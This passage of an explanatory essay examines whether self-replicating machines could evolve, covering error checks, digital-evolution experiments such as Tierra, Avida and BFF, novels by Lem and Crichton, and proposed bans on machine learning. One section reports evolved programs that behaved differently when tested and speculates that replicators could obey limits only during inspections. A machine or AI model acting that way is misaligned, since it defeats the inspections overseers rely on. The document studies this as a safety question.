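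Faults could be shared in several ways. A worn tool in the parent might put the same manufacturing error into all three checkers. If one processor both copied and checked the blueprint, a defect in it could cause an error and then keep the check from catching it. Google's defective chips tend to repeat the same mistakes, so running a calculation twice on one chip may give the same wrong answer. A single radiation hit can also defeat voting. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* cites a 2005 analysis of reprogrammable chips by Sterpone and Violante, in which up to 13 per cent of such hits defeated triple redundancy because they altered the chip's wiring.

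Cells have a similar weakness, in that the failure of one check can weaken another. By the rates in the table, losing proofreading makes copying about 170 times less accurate in normal bacteria, but only about 34 times in bacteria that already lack mismatch repair. Tanneur and colleagues attribute the difference to mismatch repair becoming overloaded when proofreading stops, so that it misses errors it would normally catch.

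Testing new checkers would offer limited protection. Some of Google's chips passed the manufacturer's tests but deteriorated later. On one type of server, tests before deployment found only 12 per cent of the defective machines. When Google returned suspect chips for analysis, manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36 per cent of cases. A data centre can buy a replacement for a doubtful chip, but a replicator has to make its own.

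Better design could make a check much less likely to approve a faulty copy. One example is Freitas and Merkle's idea of a checksum that serves as an activation key. If the machine needs the number itself to unlock its instructions, a broken comparison cannot start construction. Encrypting the blueprint has the same advantage, because construction does not depend on a single switch that could get stuck.

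### Whether selection would remove the check

A lineage permanently loses its check only if the checker misses a blueprint error that removes the checker from later copies. Whether such a lineage then spreads depends on what it gains and loses by skipping the check.

A machine that skips checking its copied blueprint saves time, but it loses copies to errors that a working check would have caught before the machine wasted materials on them. As a rule of thumb, selection favours skipping the check if the share of replication time saved is larger than the share of copies spoiled. If errors affect 1 per cent of copies and a ten-second check takes up 10 per cent of a 100-second replication time, selection would favour skipping it. For a factory that takes a year to copy itself, ten seconds are less than a millionth of the replication time, so selection would favour keeping the check. Designers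 of fast replicators could remove the advantage of skipping the check by running it while the machine builds other parts.

More accurate copying weakens selection for the checker. If e were 10^-15 instead of 10^-12, only one copy in 100,000 would be faulty, and a lineage that lost its checker would be at almost no disadvantage.

Evidence from biology is mixed on whether accuracy slows copying. *Mutation Rates, Mutation Frequencies, and Proofreading-Repair Activities in RNA Virus Genetics* lists a trade-off between speed and accuracy as one possible reason why RNA viruses make so many errors. Yet Tanneur and colleagues found no substantial difference in growth when they disabled both of their bacterium's error checks. The error rate later fell in all four lines without either check, in one case about 50-fold. The mutations that lowered it occurred in one of the genes responsible for the errors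 more often than chance would explain, which suggests that selection was restoring accuracy.

Selection can also favour less accurate copying. Tanneur and colleagues note that error-prone bacteria do well when new mutations are especially useful, for example when they face antibiotics. Ellery describes a similar process in cancer, where natural selection among a body's cells favours those that have lost their DNA repair systems. Normal human cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions, as the caps on their chromosomes wear down, but cancer cells can rebuild the caps. Ellery concluded that counters meant to limit a machine's generations would be vulnerable to the same kind of runaway.

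A short outbreak would leave little time for machines that had lost their error checker to become common. If one in a billion of the 7 × 10^18 escaped errors disabled the checker permanently, the first such machine would appear after about 76 of the 109 doublings. Even if its lineage copied itself 11 per cent faster, it would number only about 100 billion at the end, a negligible share of the 7 × 10^32 machines. Losing the checker would be far more serious in a population that lasted thousands of generations.

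### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful measurement would be the rate of undetected errors in the whole process, from reading the parent's blueprint to starting work on the copy. Error rates for memory or a radio link cover only one step. Engineers could feed deliberately corrupted blueprints to many checkers and count how often each approves one. They could also damage copiers and checkers with heat, radiation and worn tools to measure how often the two fail together. Finally, they could compare how fast machines replicate with and without the check.

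Such tests are practical for a modest population. Ellery and Eiben's 13 generations would produce about 1.6 million machines. If 1 per cent of copies had errors, a checker that wrongly approved no more than one faulty blueprint in 1.6 million would keep the expected number of faulty copies it approved to 0.01. By a standard statistical rule, about 5 million tests without a failure would demonstrate that error rate with 95 per cent confidence. At ten seconds per test, a thousand checkers could finish in less than a day, without anyone building a replicator.

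The same method fails for 7 × 10^32 machines, because it would take about 2 × 10^31 tests. Engineers would have to test each checker separately and multiply the failure rates, which is valid only if the checkers fail independently. A shared fault that occurred once in 10^21 checks would make the calculation wrong, and no feasible experiment could detect it.

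## Would random changes ever improve a machine?

In a large enough population, some blueprint errors will get past any checker. The lineage still cannot evolve if every one of these errors ruins its machine, which is what Drexler and Merkle expected of engineered replicators. But self-copying computer programs have repeatedly improved through random changes. Much of the dispute is therefore about how closely such programs resemble physical machines.

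### The brittleness argument

Drexler's paper comparing how well biological and mechanical systems can evolve, whose summary is reproduced in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, argued that a system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates, and occasionally benefits from, uncoordinated structural changes made one at a time. After each change, it must still work well enough to compete. Organisms meet this condition because all their ancestors had to. A designed machine need not meet it, because an engineer can change many parts at once, and the versions in between only have to make sense on paper.

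A commentary on the paper from the Foresight Institute gives the example of a machine with quarter-inch pipes. Switching to half-inch pipes would also require new fittings, valves and supports. If a mutation widened only the pipes, they would no longer connect to anything. If the change takes ten separate mutations, and each occurs in one copy in a million, all ten occur together in one copy in 10^60.

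Yudkowsky, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, traced the difference to how the designs came about. Evolution reached every living design through small random changes, so designs close to a living one are likely to work too. A human designer reasons from one design to a distant one, and nothing in that process ensures that nearby designs would work. Freitas and Merkle concluded that random errors in a machine designed this way would be unlikely to produce a working design, let alone a better one.

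Designing machines for efficiency in factories may also make them brittle. In a Foresight Institute chapter on accidents, Merkle expects a rigid machine to do better in a factory that supplies every part, whereas bacteria need the flexibility to synthesise all twenty amino acids and many other compounds.

One of Futurismic's readers objected that computers often keep working with a damaged disk, and that some programs still run with parts of their code missing. Another thought the comparison between organisms and machines unfair, because people count an organism as working if it survives and reproduces, but a machine only if it does everything it was designed to do. The second objection is serious for runaway replicators, since a machine that is useless to its owner can still start a line of copies.

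The Foresight Institute's commentary raises a different objection, that evolution changes the blueprint, and a rigid machine can have a flexible blueprint. If the blueprint gives the pipe size once, and the constructor works out the fittings, valves and supports from it, a single mutation can change them all together. Designers who want to prevent evolution would have to specify each part separately, which makes the blueprint longer.

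Even a brittle design contains settings that can vary a little, such as the speed of an arm or the time allowed for a part to cool. Engineers usually leave a margin of safety in these settings, and a mutation that reduced the margin might speed up copying. The brittleness argument is therefore weaker for changes to these settings than for changes to the arrangement of parts.

### Tierra and Avida

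In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray put a self-copying program he had written, 80 instructions long, into a computer world called Tierra. The program measured its own length, reserved a free block of memory and copied itself there. Tierra flipped bits at random and deleted old or faulty programs when the memory filled up.

Parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Ray showed how a single flipped bit could produce one by turning a marker in the middle of the ancestor into the marker for the end. The program then measured its length as 45 and copied only that much. Some later programs resisted the parasites, and others took over the parasites' processing time. Elsewhere in Tierra, programs shrank to 22 instructions and could still copy themselves without a host.

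Nobody designed these improvements in copying, but Ray had designed Tierra's language to allow them. He considered ordinary machine code too brittle to evolve, partly because its instructions refer to exact numerical addresses, so one wrong digit sends the program to the wrong place. Tierra's programs instead found code by searching for a matching pattern. Because Ray thought he had to build in evolvability, his success supports part of Drexler's case.

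Tierra's parasites were simpler than their ancestor, but Avida, a later system, has produced more complicated programs. It gives extra processing time to programs that carry out certain calculations, which lets them copy themselves faster. In 2003 Richard Lenski and his colleagues used Avida to study a function called EQU, which compares two strings of bits and marks the places where they agree. The shortest known program for EQU took 19 instructions.

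Lenski's team started 50 populations from an ancestor that could copy itself but do no calculations. Avida rewarded EQU the most and eight simpler functions less. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. When the team rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of another 50.

The first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they depended on many earlier ones. Most of these had spread because they helped programs perform simpler functions. A few were harmful when they appeared and became useful only in combination with later mutations. No particular simpler function was essential, because different populations evolved EQU by different routes.

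A complex ability can therefore evolve without foresight if enough of the steps towards it are useful. This condition would often be hard for a machine to meet. A lineage that depends on purified metal would gain nothing from half the equipment for smelting ore, and the unfinished equipment would slow its copying. In Avida, the experimenters supplied rewards for the intermediate steps.

### Survival of the flattest

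Another Avida experiment tested whether evolution can make programs less brittle. In 2001 Claus Wilke and his colleagues took 40 ancestors and let each evolve in two separate populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the leading program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The team then had the programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at various mutation rates. The faster program won when mutations were rare, but the slower one won in all 12 pairs when mutations were common enough.

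The slow programs won because mutations did less damage to their offspring. The slower type in Bull and colleagues' example outlasts the faster one for the same reason. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because they picture designs as points in a landscape where height represents copying speed. A robust design sits on a low, broad hill, where a small step in any direction barely changes the height.

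Brittleness is therefore not necessarily permanent. If machines copy inaccurately for long enough, selection can favour variants that tolerate errors, and their descendants may find it easier to evolve in other ways. Accurate copying would remove most of this pressure. The process also requires a first variant that is both viable and more tolerant, and the programs in the experiment could already mutate into many such variants at the start.

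### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both started with a program that somebody had written, but the experiments in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes. Their main system, BFF, uses a very simple programming language in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. BFF contains 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. It repeatedly joins two programs end to end, runs them as one and separates them again. The programs can overwrite themselves and each other while they run, but nothing in the system rewards copying.

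Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. This happened about as often without random mutations. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

A follow-up by Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, has revised this conclusion. They developed a test in *BFF* that detects a self-copier as soon as it appears, before it has spread. BFF produced its first one after about 5 million programs on average. The team then mutated programs without letting them interact, giving each byte a 1 in 100 chance of being replaced each round. When all new byte values were equally likely, it took 440 million programs to find a self-copier. When half of the new bytes were instructions or one other useful value, it took only about a million. Interaction was still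 necessary for a self-copier to spread, but random changes weighted toward useful values found the first one faster.

The outcome thus depended heavily on which mistakes were common. The tuned mutations were over 400 times as effective as the uniform ones at the same rate. An estimate of how often errors would improve a physical machine would likewise need to account for the kinds of errors its copier makes.

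Knierim and colleagues found that about one in 29 million random programs was a self-copier, roughly the chance of getting three particular bytes right. In a version of another language, Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest self-copier they could write for it was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version. Self-copiers often took over quickly when the team put one in, but none arose from random code, even after billions of executions.

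A particular string of 25 bytes has one chance in about 10^60 of turning up at random. Other strings would also copy themselves, but evidently too few to make a self-copier likely. A blueprint for a physical replicator would be far longer, so these experiments give no reason to expect such a blueprint to arise from random instructions. But a runaway would begin with a working machine, so what happened to the self-copying programs after they appeared is more relevant.

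### How the programs improved

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, followed this for a million rounds. Their programs were 32 bytes long and ran on a simulation of a real microprocessor, the Z80. In each round, each program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one of its bytes changed at random. Programs that correctly calculated a given formula were more likely to interact with others, but they still had to copy themselves.

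The first successful self-copiers needed a separate pair of instructions for every two bytes they copied, which took up the whole program. A later type used LDIR, a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. Its copying code took only a few bytes, which left room for calculations. This type also tolerated mutations better, and it eventually replaced the first type even when there was no reward for calculating.

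When Cicala and colleagues removed LDIR and two related instructions, the programs still evolved another improvement, a loop that copied one byte at a time. It spread much more slowly, and without the reward for calculating, it had not fully taken over after ten million rounds.

As in Avida, the programs also needed stepping stones. Cicala and colleagues divided 524,288 programs into 32 groups with different formulas and let the groups exchange a little material. Solutions to easy formulas then helped other groups solve harder ones. When all the programs worked on one formula at a time, they solved at most 15 of the simplest formulas, even with partial credit for coming close.

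Self-copying programs do not always improve. In Coreworld, an earlier system that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe, researchers introduced a fairly complex, working self-copier. It failed to take over, and its own copying errors eventually drove it extinct. Simple self-copiers of two instructions, however, often did well.

### Why a physical machine would be harder to improve

A program does not have to build the computer it runs on. No matter how badly a mutation damages the program, the processor keeps working and runs the next one. LDIR is in effect a ready-made copier that a program can operate with a few bytes. A physical replicator's blueprint has to describe the copier, so a mutation can break the copier too. The machine must also keep its chemistry and supply chain working. A mutation that substituted a better alloy, for example, would be useless unless the machine could also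 find the ore, smelt it at the right temperature and shape the result.

Some newer experiments include constraints of this kind. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), programs use energy from a single budget to run, interact and copy themselves, but they still do not have to build a power supply.

Whether a machine can copy itself, let alone improve, also depends on the laws of its world. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) presents a grid world that can carry out any computation but provably cannot support any nontrivial self-replication. Its moving parts halt when they meet or reach a place that another has already visited, so they cannot pass on the information that copying would require.

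The number of trials also differs. In each run, Cicala and colleagues' system made about 8 billion random changes. If 1 per cent of machine copies contained an error, as in the earlier example of a blueprint of 10 billion bits, it would take 800 billion machines to try as many changes. Ellery and Eiben's 1.6 million lunar machines would try only about 16,000. But 800 billion of Freitas's smallest replicators would weigh little more than a milligram, so the number of trials is no obstacle for microscopic machines. But they would reach 800 billion after about 40 doublings, which leaves much less time than a million rounds for one improvement to build on another.

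### Simulated machines: JohnnyVon and Lano's blocks

Some simulations come closer to physical machines by including moving parts. *Self-Replicating Strands that Self-Assemble into User-Specified Meshes* (Ewaschuk and Turney, 2005) describes two versions of JohnnyVon, in which small machines drift in a simulated liquid and join into strands. Loose machines attach along a strand until they form a second strand, which breaks away. The first version has two types of machine, standing for 0 and 1, and a strand can carry any sequence of them, but the sequence has no effect on anything else. The second version has four types, and the sequence determines the shape into which a strand folds once loose machines become scarce. The folded strands join into a mesh and no longer copy themselves.

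In either version of JohnnyVon, a miscopied strand would probably replicate as well as its parent, because the copying works for any sequence. In the second version, the strand might fold into the wrong shape, which would spoil the mesh but give the strand no advantage in copying. Selection would therefore have little to act on, leaving very little room for improvement, unless a shortage of one type of machine favoured strands that needed less of it.

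Ewaschuk and Turney contrast this with Christopher Langton's self-replicating loops, patterns of about a hundred cells that copy themselves on a grid. If the initial loop is changed, it will probably stop copying itself. A simple replicator may therefore keep copying after a change or stop, depending on whether its sequence also operates the copying machinery.

In Lano's mechanical design, the instruction tape describes the machinery. Lano expects that flipping a single bit on the tape would have little effect, because the machines depend mainly on the position and direction of their active blocks, which push, glue or sort. Inserting or deleting bits would have profound effects, because the builder places blocks in the order the tape lists them, so if one is missing, every later block ends up in the wrong place. Lano also warns that a jam in one machine can stop the entire system, because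 the machines depend on one another.

Lano's expectation about single bits comes from reasoning about the design, and there is some reason to doubt it. Four bits per block allow 16 types of block, and Lano's estimate uses all of them: one simple, one that dissolves and 14 that are active. Flipping one bit in the code for a simple block can produce four other codes, and at most one of them is the code for the dissolving block, so at least three of the four possible flips would turn the simple block into an active one.

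Many of these extra blocks might still be harmless because, in the simulation, a pushing block stays still if pushing would break a glued structure. A real motor in the same position might bend the frame or burn out. An extra gluing block on the surface could be worse, even in the simulation, because it might stick the machine to whatever it was building.

### Losing a limit and gaining an ability

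A copying error can make a lineage dangerous without improving the machine in any general sense. If the original machine can already live in the wild and is held back only by a built-in limit, such as a termination date, an error that breaks the limit is enough. The Foresight Institute's chapter compares building such a machine to wiring a house with dynamite and relying on a safety catch.

By contrast, a machine that depends on special chemicals would have to acquire new abilities to escape. The chapter compares this to a car that starts refuelling itself from tree sap, and adds, "Crashes and explosions occur in machinery by accident, but complex new capabilities don't."

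The difference is partly a matter of counting. There are usually many ways to break a part but few ways to make a particular new one. Suppose that changing any one of 1,000 bits would disable a limit without stopping the machine, while a new ability requires particular changes to several bits at once. With the error rate of 10^-12 per bit from the earlier example, and no checks, the expected number of copies in which each would occur is:

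| Machines built | Limit lost | Two particular changes at once | Three particular changes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 0.0016 | 1.6 × 10^-18 | 1.6 × 10^-30 |
| 10^18 | 1 billion | 0.000001 | 10^-18 |
| 7 × 10^32 | 7 × 10^23 | 700 million | 0.0007 |

The middle row corresponds to less than 2 kilograms of Freitas's smallest replicators. The limit fails a billion times in that population, but even two particular changes are very unlikely to occur together. Even a population that had converted the whole biosphere would be too small to produce a new ability that takes dozens of coordinated changes.

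However, the changes do not have to occur together if machines with only some of them still copy normally. In that case, after the 109 doublings needed to reach the largest population in the table, about a hundred machines would have all three particular changes, instead of almost certainly none. This is why the stepping stones in Avida are so important. The brittleness argument rules out large jumps, but it also needs evidence that there is no path of small, harmless steps.

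The programs also lost functions more readily than they gained them. Tierra's parasites arose by losing the code for copying. In Cicala and colleagues' experiment, the number of solved formulas fell when the first self-copiers spread, because the copying code took up all the space and displaced programs that could calculate. A limit on copying is even more likely to be lost than the ability to calculate, because losing the limit can directly increase the number of copies.

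Designers can make a limit on replication harder to lose by making other functions depend on it. The guidelines that Freitas and Merkle reproduce suggest routing control signals throughout a machine so that its parts cannot work independently. For example, if the clock that ends replication also coordinates the arms, a broken clock stops the machine. A mutation could still change the stored end date without damaging the clock, so the date would need separate protection, such as encryption.

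Tests can also create loopholes. Cicala and colleagues' system ran each program once to test its calculations and separately to let it interact with other programs. In some experiments, they penalised programs for taking many steps during the test. A few lineages evolved to stop early when a certain part of the processor's memory contained a nonzero number. This happened in 15 out of 16 tests but never at the start of an interaction, so these programs behaved differently when tested. This only saved the programs steps, but a replicator lineage might similarly evolve to stay within a limit during inspections and exceed it at other times, if inspections differed detectably from normal operation. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing machines under ordinary working conditions.

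Brittleness therefore protects well against the escape of a factory machine that cannot live in the wild, because the machine would need many new abilities to escape. It protects much less against free-living replicators and interstellar probes, because they already need these abilities to do their work and a single error might remove what restrains them. Its protection against predatory probes is somewhere in between, depending on whether the original probes can already take one another apart for salvage.

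### An experiment that would decide the matter

The dispute depends on what share of blueprint errors produces a machine that still copies itself, copies faster or has lost a limit. Engineers with a working physical replicator could measure this. They would make many blueprints with one random error each, using flips, insertions and deletions in the proportions the copier produces. They would build a machine from each blueprint in a sealed laboratory, supply it with an artificial part it cannot make, and record whether it copies itself, how quickly, and whether each of its limits still works.

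The number of tests needed would depend on the planned population. Engineers would have to test about 48,000 mutants and find no improvement to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one improvement is expected among the 16,000 faulty copies in Ellery and Eiben's population of machines. The same number of tests would show how often errors disable a limit. As with tests of checkers, no feasible number of tests would be enough for 7 × 10^32 machines.

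Testing single errors would not show whether several small changes could together lead to an improvement. To test this, engineers would let the surviving mutants copy themselves for hundreds of generations with a limited supply of parts, then have their descendants compete with machines built from the original blueprint. A variant with a 5 per cent advantage needs about 200 generations to take over a population of a thousand. That is a little over eight days for machines that copy themselves in an hour, but it would be two centuries for NASA's lunar factory. The experiment therefore requires a small, fast replicator, and its results might not apply to a large factory.

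Engineers have no such replicator yet, so they would have to start with simulations, and Lano's system would be a good candidate. It needs at least about 2,280 blocks. At four bits per block, its tape would contain about 9,000 bits, few enough to flip or delete each one in turn. Repeating the test with parts that can break, jam and run out of energy would show how much of the system's tolerance of these changes comes from its design and how much from simulating parts that never fail.

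## Does a catastrophe need intelligent machines?

A blueprint error can remove a machine's limit on copying itself without making it more intelligent. The grey goo scenario doesn't require machines that think, and the factories in "Autofac" strip the country of resources by following instructions. But in some stories about runaway machines, swarms learn to outwit people, and Ellery and Eiben wanted to keep their lunar replicators from learning at all.

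Intelligence here means the ability to predict the results of different actions and choose between them, even in situations that neither designers nor past selection prepared a machine for. A machine can be extremely complicated without being intelligent. The question of whether a catastrophe needs intelligent machines has several parts, which have different answers. Machines might need intelligence to multiply or to survive attempts to stop them, their makers might need it to build the first one, and machines that started without it might evolve it later.

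### Growth without thought

Bacteria multiply explosively without intelligence. Freitas wrote that the fastest kinds double in 15 to 20 minutes, and cited an estimate of 5 × 10^30 bacteria on Earth. A single bacterium that doubled every 20 minutes would have that many descendants after 102 doublings, or 34 hours. Hunger, predators and crowding prevent this, and a cleverer bacterium would face the same limits. Invasive species also spread without becoming more intelligent. Cane toads are no more intelligent in Australia than in their native Americas, but they left most of their natural enemies behind.

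Freitas noted that the fastest-growing bacteria digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity, whereas grey goo would have to live on almost anything. Digesting more materials takes more machinery, but not necessarily intelligence. Many bacteria start making the enzymes for a particular sugar when they detect it, and a machine could have thousands of similar fixed rules.

Replicators that consume only one material might do great damage. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk could come from fairly simple ones with a single behaviour and an energy-rich food source. His main example was tyre rubber and the tar that binds asphalt. He estimated that the world's roads contain about 3 × 10^13 kg of asphalt, equal to 0.6 per cent of the mass of all living things by his figures. Vehicles would carry the machines from road to road, so they would not need to navigate. Freitas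 thought that regular monitoring and decontamination might stop them.

Scientists consider one mindless replicator, mirror-image bacteria, a serious ecological risk. These bacteria are still hypothetical. Their molecules would mirror those of ordinary life, as a left glove mirrors a right one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems and predators might largely fail to stop such bacteria, which could then spread through ecosystems and infect people, animals and plants. They recommended against creating them without strong evidence that they would be safe. The danger they described comes from what the bacteria would be made of, and it would exist even if every copy were identical.

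### Intelligence in the makers

Somebody would have to build the first mirror-image bacterium, and Freitas thought the same of grey goo. He wrote that machines able to consume the biosphere could emerge only after long and purposeful work, or from deliberate experiments to create general-purpose artificial life, and were highly unlikely to arise purely by accident. In *Don't let Crichton's Prey scare you*, a response to a novel about escaped nanorobots, Phoenix (2003) judged that grey goo would be far more complex than a car and probably more complex than the Space Shuttle.

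If they are right, a catastrophe needs intelligence, but all of it could come from the people who make the machines. A landmine, for example, takes skilled engineers to design but does not understand what steps on it.

The makers might not have to understand their machine fully, either. Freitas mentioned that experimenters could use genetic algorithms, which breed designs on a computer by repeatedly mutating them and keeping the best. In the digital experiments described earlier, self-copying programs evolved better ways to copy themselves that nobody had designed. But people still had to build the computer worlds where the programs ran, and anyone who bred physical replicators would have to build working machines to test.

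Inventing a design also takes more skill than using one. Joy, whose warning Dyson quoted in The New York Review of Books, feared that the new technologies would let individuals and small groups cause mass destruction, because the technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. If a complete blueprint for a free-living replicator became public, people who could never have designed it could build one, provided they had equipment capable of making the first machine.

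### Lem's *The Invincible*

People will try to stop a replicator once it is loose. In his novel *The Invincible* (1964), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined simple, mindless machines that prevail against such efforts. In *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, her foreword to a recent edition of the novel, the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles explains how they do so.

A spaceship lands on the planet Regis III to look for a missing sister ship. One of its scientists suggests that an alien vessel landed there millions of years ago, and that its crew died but its self-copying machines survived. The machines then competed with the planet's native life and with one another. The winners include swarms of tiny flying machines that run on sunlight. Each machine is simple and easily replaced, but together they generate electromagnetic fields that reduce human attackers to the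 mental state of infants.

Hayles attributes their small size to solar power, because a smaller machine needs less energy. Freitas's calculations for airborne dust support this. The sunlight a machine collects is proportional to the square of its radius, but the material it needs for a copy is proportional to the cube. If sunlight limits copying, replication time is therefore proportional to radius. Freitas's figures give between 3 and 15 hours for a machine with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre, and a tenth of that time for one with a tenth of the radius. Selection for fast copying would thus favour smaller machines, and a large computer would be among the first parts lost. The machines would stop shrinking when they had no room to spare for a blueprint or for protection against ultraviolet light.

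A swarm can do more than its members can alone. Hayles describes simulations of fish, birds and bees in which each animal responds only to the four or five nearest to it, following rules that take a few lines of code. When a predator approaches, the closest fish turns away and the rest of the school follows, so most of the fish escape without having detected the predator themselves.

These simulations show that simple rules can coordinate movement, but not that a swarm could defeat a kind of weapon it had never encountered. In the novel, the swarm only reacts, which is a weakness. The ship's navigator, Rohan, walks among the machines and returns unharmed, partly because a device conceals his brain activity and partly because he does nothing to provoke them. According to the page on *The Invincible* at Lem's official site, Lem.pl, machines fight by reflex until they are destroyed, and only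 beings that reason can choose to stop.

### Surviving countermeasures without a plan

Outside fiction, Freitas worked out how large a defending force would have to be. Suppose that a defender takes a time t_d to find and destroy one replicator, that replicators copy themselves in a time τ, and that machines on both sides weigh about the same. The defenders can stop the population from growing if

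mass of defenders ≥ (t_d ÷ τ) × mass of replicators

With t_d at 10 seconds and τ at 1,000 seconds, defenders that weigh 1 per cent as much as the replicators are enough. If the replicators are so hard to find that t_d rises to 1,000 seconds, the defenders must weigh as much as the replicators. Good camouflage could make this difference, and it can evolve without planning, as it did in stick insects.

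Freitas listed three advantages for the defenders. They can build their machines in advance, those machines only have to fight while the replicators also have to copy themselves, and breaking a complex machine usually takes less time and energy than building one. He warned that only the first advantage remains fully effective against machines designed to multiply quietly, then stop copying and attack. Even the switch from copying to attacking would not require intelligence, because designers could build in a timer.

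People have another advantage over mindless machines because they can change methods as soon as one fails. A lineage without intelligence can respond only if it already contains a suitable variant or if one appears by mutation. Bacteria have become resistant to antibiotics this way, but they had enormous populations and decades of exposure. A small, recent outbreak of nearly identical machines would have neither. Intelligence would therefore help replicators most when they are still few and people are attacking them in several ways. A population that has already spread around the world could survive even if it responded to attacks much less effectively.

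### Crichton's *Prey*

The American novelist Michael Crichton gave the opposite answer to Lem's in *Prey* (2002), the thriller to which Phoenix was responding. His machines become more dangerous because they become cleverer. A company develops flying nanorobots for military surveillance, with software that lets them act in groups and learn from experience. A swarm gets loose in the desert. According to The New Atlantis, the swarm evolves by the hour, growing stronger and smarter with each generation, until it can take human form. Other nanorobots live inside people and gradually control their minds. Crichton wrote in an introductory chapter that he meant the book's warning seriously.

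Phoenix found several faults in how the swarm learns. In the novel, bacteria produce chemicals that separate assemblers turn into robots, so the robots do not build copies of themselves. The swarm is supposed to learn because ineffective robots die and better ones survive to reproduce, but Crichton does not explain how a successful robot's program gets back to the assemblers. In Lewontin's terms, the robots vary and some survive better than others, but there is no inheritance, so the next generation would be no better than the last.

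Inheritance alone would not make the plot plausible. Selection improves only traits that affect copying, and Phoenix pointed out that the robots cannot reproduce inside people, who contain no gallium or arsenic for their electronics. The swarm therefore could not have evolved the ability to live in a human body and influence a human mind. Phoenix also thought that in reality people would have destroyed such a swarm almost immediately, before it could improve.

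In his review of the novel, Dyson objected to the physics. The robots are small enough to pass through the narrowest blood vessels, yet they fly as fast as a man can run. Dyson put their top speed at a tenth of an inch per second, because air strongly resists the motion of such small objects. Freitas assumed 10 centimetres per second for his solar-powered defenders, which is still far slower than walking. Dyson concluded that robots would have to be as large as insects to behave like a swarm of insects. Lem's flying machines, which his characters call "flies", avoid this problem.

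Dyson thought the technical errors did not spoil the point of the story. He found the executive in charge of the project believable because she is capable and well-meaning, and sees a risky technology as the only way to save her company. On this reading, the novel's most realistic danger is a human decision made before the swarm has learned anything.

### Whether evolution would make machines intelligent

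Selection favours intelligence only when it helps a lineage replicate more than it hinders it. Hayles notes that human intelligence requires a long childhood and a large investment in each individual. An intelligent replicator would most obviously need to build a larger control system. If this added 20 per cent to the replication time, the intelligent lineage would double only 25 times while a simpler one doubled 30 times, and would end up 2^5 = 32 times less numerous than it would otherwise have been. It is hard to see how intelligence could make up for this in machines that float in sunlight and copy themselves from the air. It might well do so in machines that have to search for scattered ores, steal parts from one another or evade defenders who keep changing their methods.

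Lem did not think that evolution always favours simple machines. Brown (2026) reports in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* that Lem was convinced machine intelligence would evolve rather than be designed. In a work published in the same year as *The Invincible*, Lem wrote that evolution "constructs philosophers", while design constructs only philosophies. The two books are compatible, because evolution might produce intelligence in one environment and eliminate it in another.

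Intelligence would probably take a very long time to evolve in machines that started with none. On Earth, around three billion years passed between the first cells and the first animals with brains. Machines could have shorter generations than animals, but an outbreak like Freitas's would be finished after 109 doublings, long before it could produce an intelligent swarm like Crichton's. Interstellar probes that kept replacing themselves for millions of years would have a better chance of evolving intelligence.

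A lineage might evolve intelligence much sooner if its designers had given it a system that learns. Evolution would then only have to adapt an existing ability to a new use.

### The ban on learning and communication

Ellery and Eiben proposed to build their lunar replicators without the ability to learn while in use. The replicators' circuits of artificial neurons would use weights, numbers that determine how strongly each signal affects the next neuron. Engineers would set the weights by training the network beforehand, and the machine could not change them afterwards. Ellery and Eiben's group had begun to explore circuits that learn while in use, but the safety proposal excludes them.

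The ban causes a practical problem, which Ellery and Eiben call a "quandary". A 3D printer cannot make every circuit identical, so the same weights may produce slightly different behaviour in different machines. Each circuit therefore needs some adjustment after it is built, but a machine that can adjust its weights to suit its own parts has a rudimentary ability to learn.

One solution would be for the parent to tune a new machine's circuits and then lock them permanently. But the parent would need tuning equipment, which it might also be able to use on other circuits. In EvoSphere, a project Eiben had proposed earlier, new robots instead learn to control their bodies in a supervised "nursery", and only those that then perform well may reproduce. But a single centre builds all the robots, an arrangement that Ellery and Eiben rejected for the Moon.

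Fixed weights stop a machine from learning during its lifetime, but its lineage can still change. If the weights are part of the blueprint, a copying error can alter them, and selection can favour machines whose altered weights work better. The ban on learning therefore depends on the same error-correcting codes that protect the rest of the design.

Machines with small neural networks could also do more than it might seem. Ellery and Eiben point out that the nematode worm *C. elegans*, one of the simplest free-living land animals, has only 302 neurons in its hermaphrodite form. They suggest this as a possible minimum size for a replicator's network, which engineers could divide into smaller parts. The worm can find food, avoid danger and reproduce, though it does not have to do industrial tasks such as smelting metal.

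The second part of the ban would let machines receive messages but not transmit them to one another. This should keep a thousand small networks from pooling their computing power and acting as one large one. It would not prevent the simpler coordination that Hayles describes, because a fish needs only to see its neighbours, and a machine with a camera could do the same. Designers would also have to decide whether a machine may report faults to its owners. Other machines might pick up these reports, but without them the owners would find it harder to notice that something has gone wrong. Ellery and Eiben left the details of these rules for later.

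Ellery and Eiben also considered allowing machines to learn and evolve within limits. Engineers could build some knowledge into a network before it starts learning, or choose the standard by which designs succeed. They doubted that this would work, and argued that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control. This seems too strong as a general rule, since their own plan combines several partial safeguards. The warning fits best where people rely on a single untested measure.

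### Deliberate redesign

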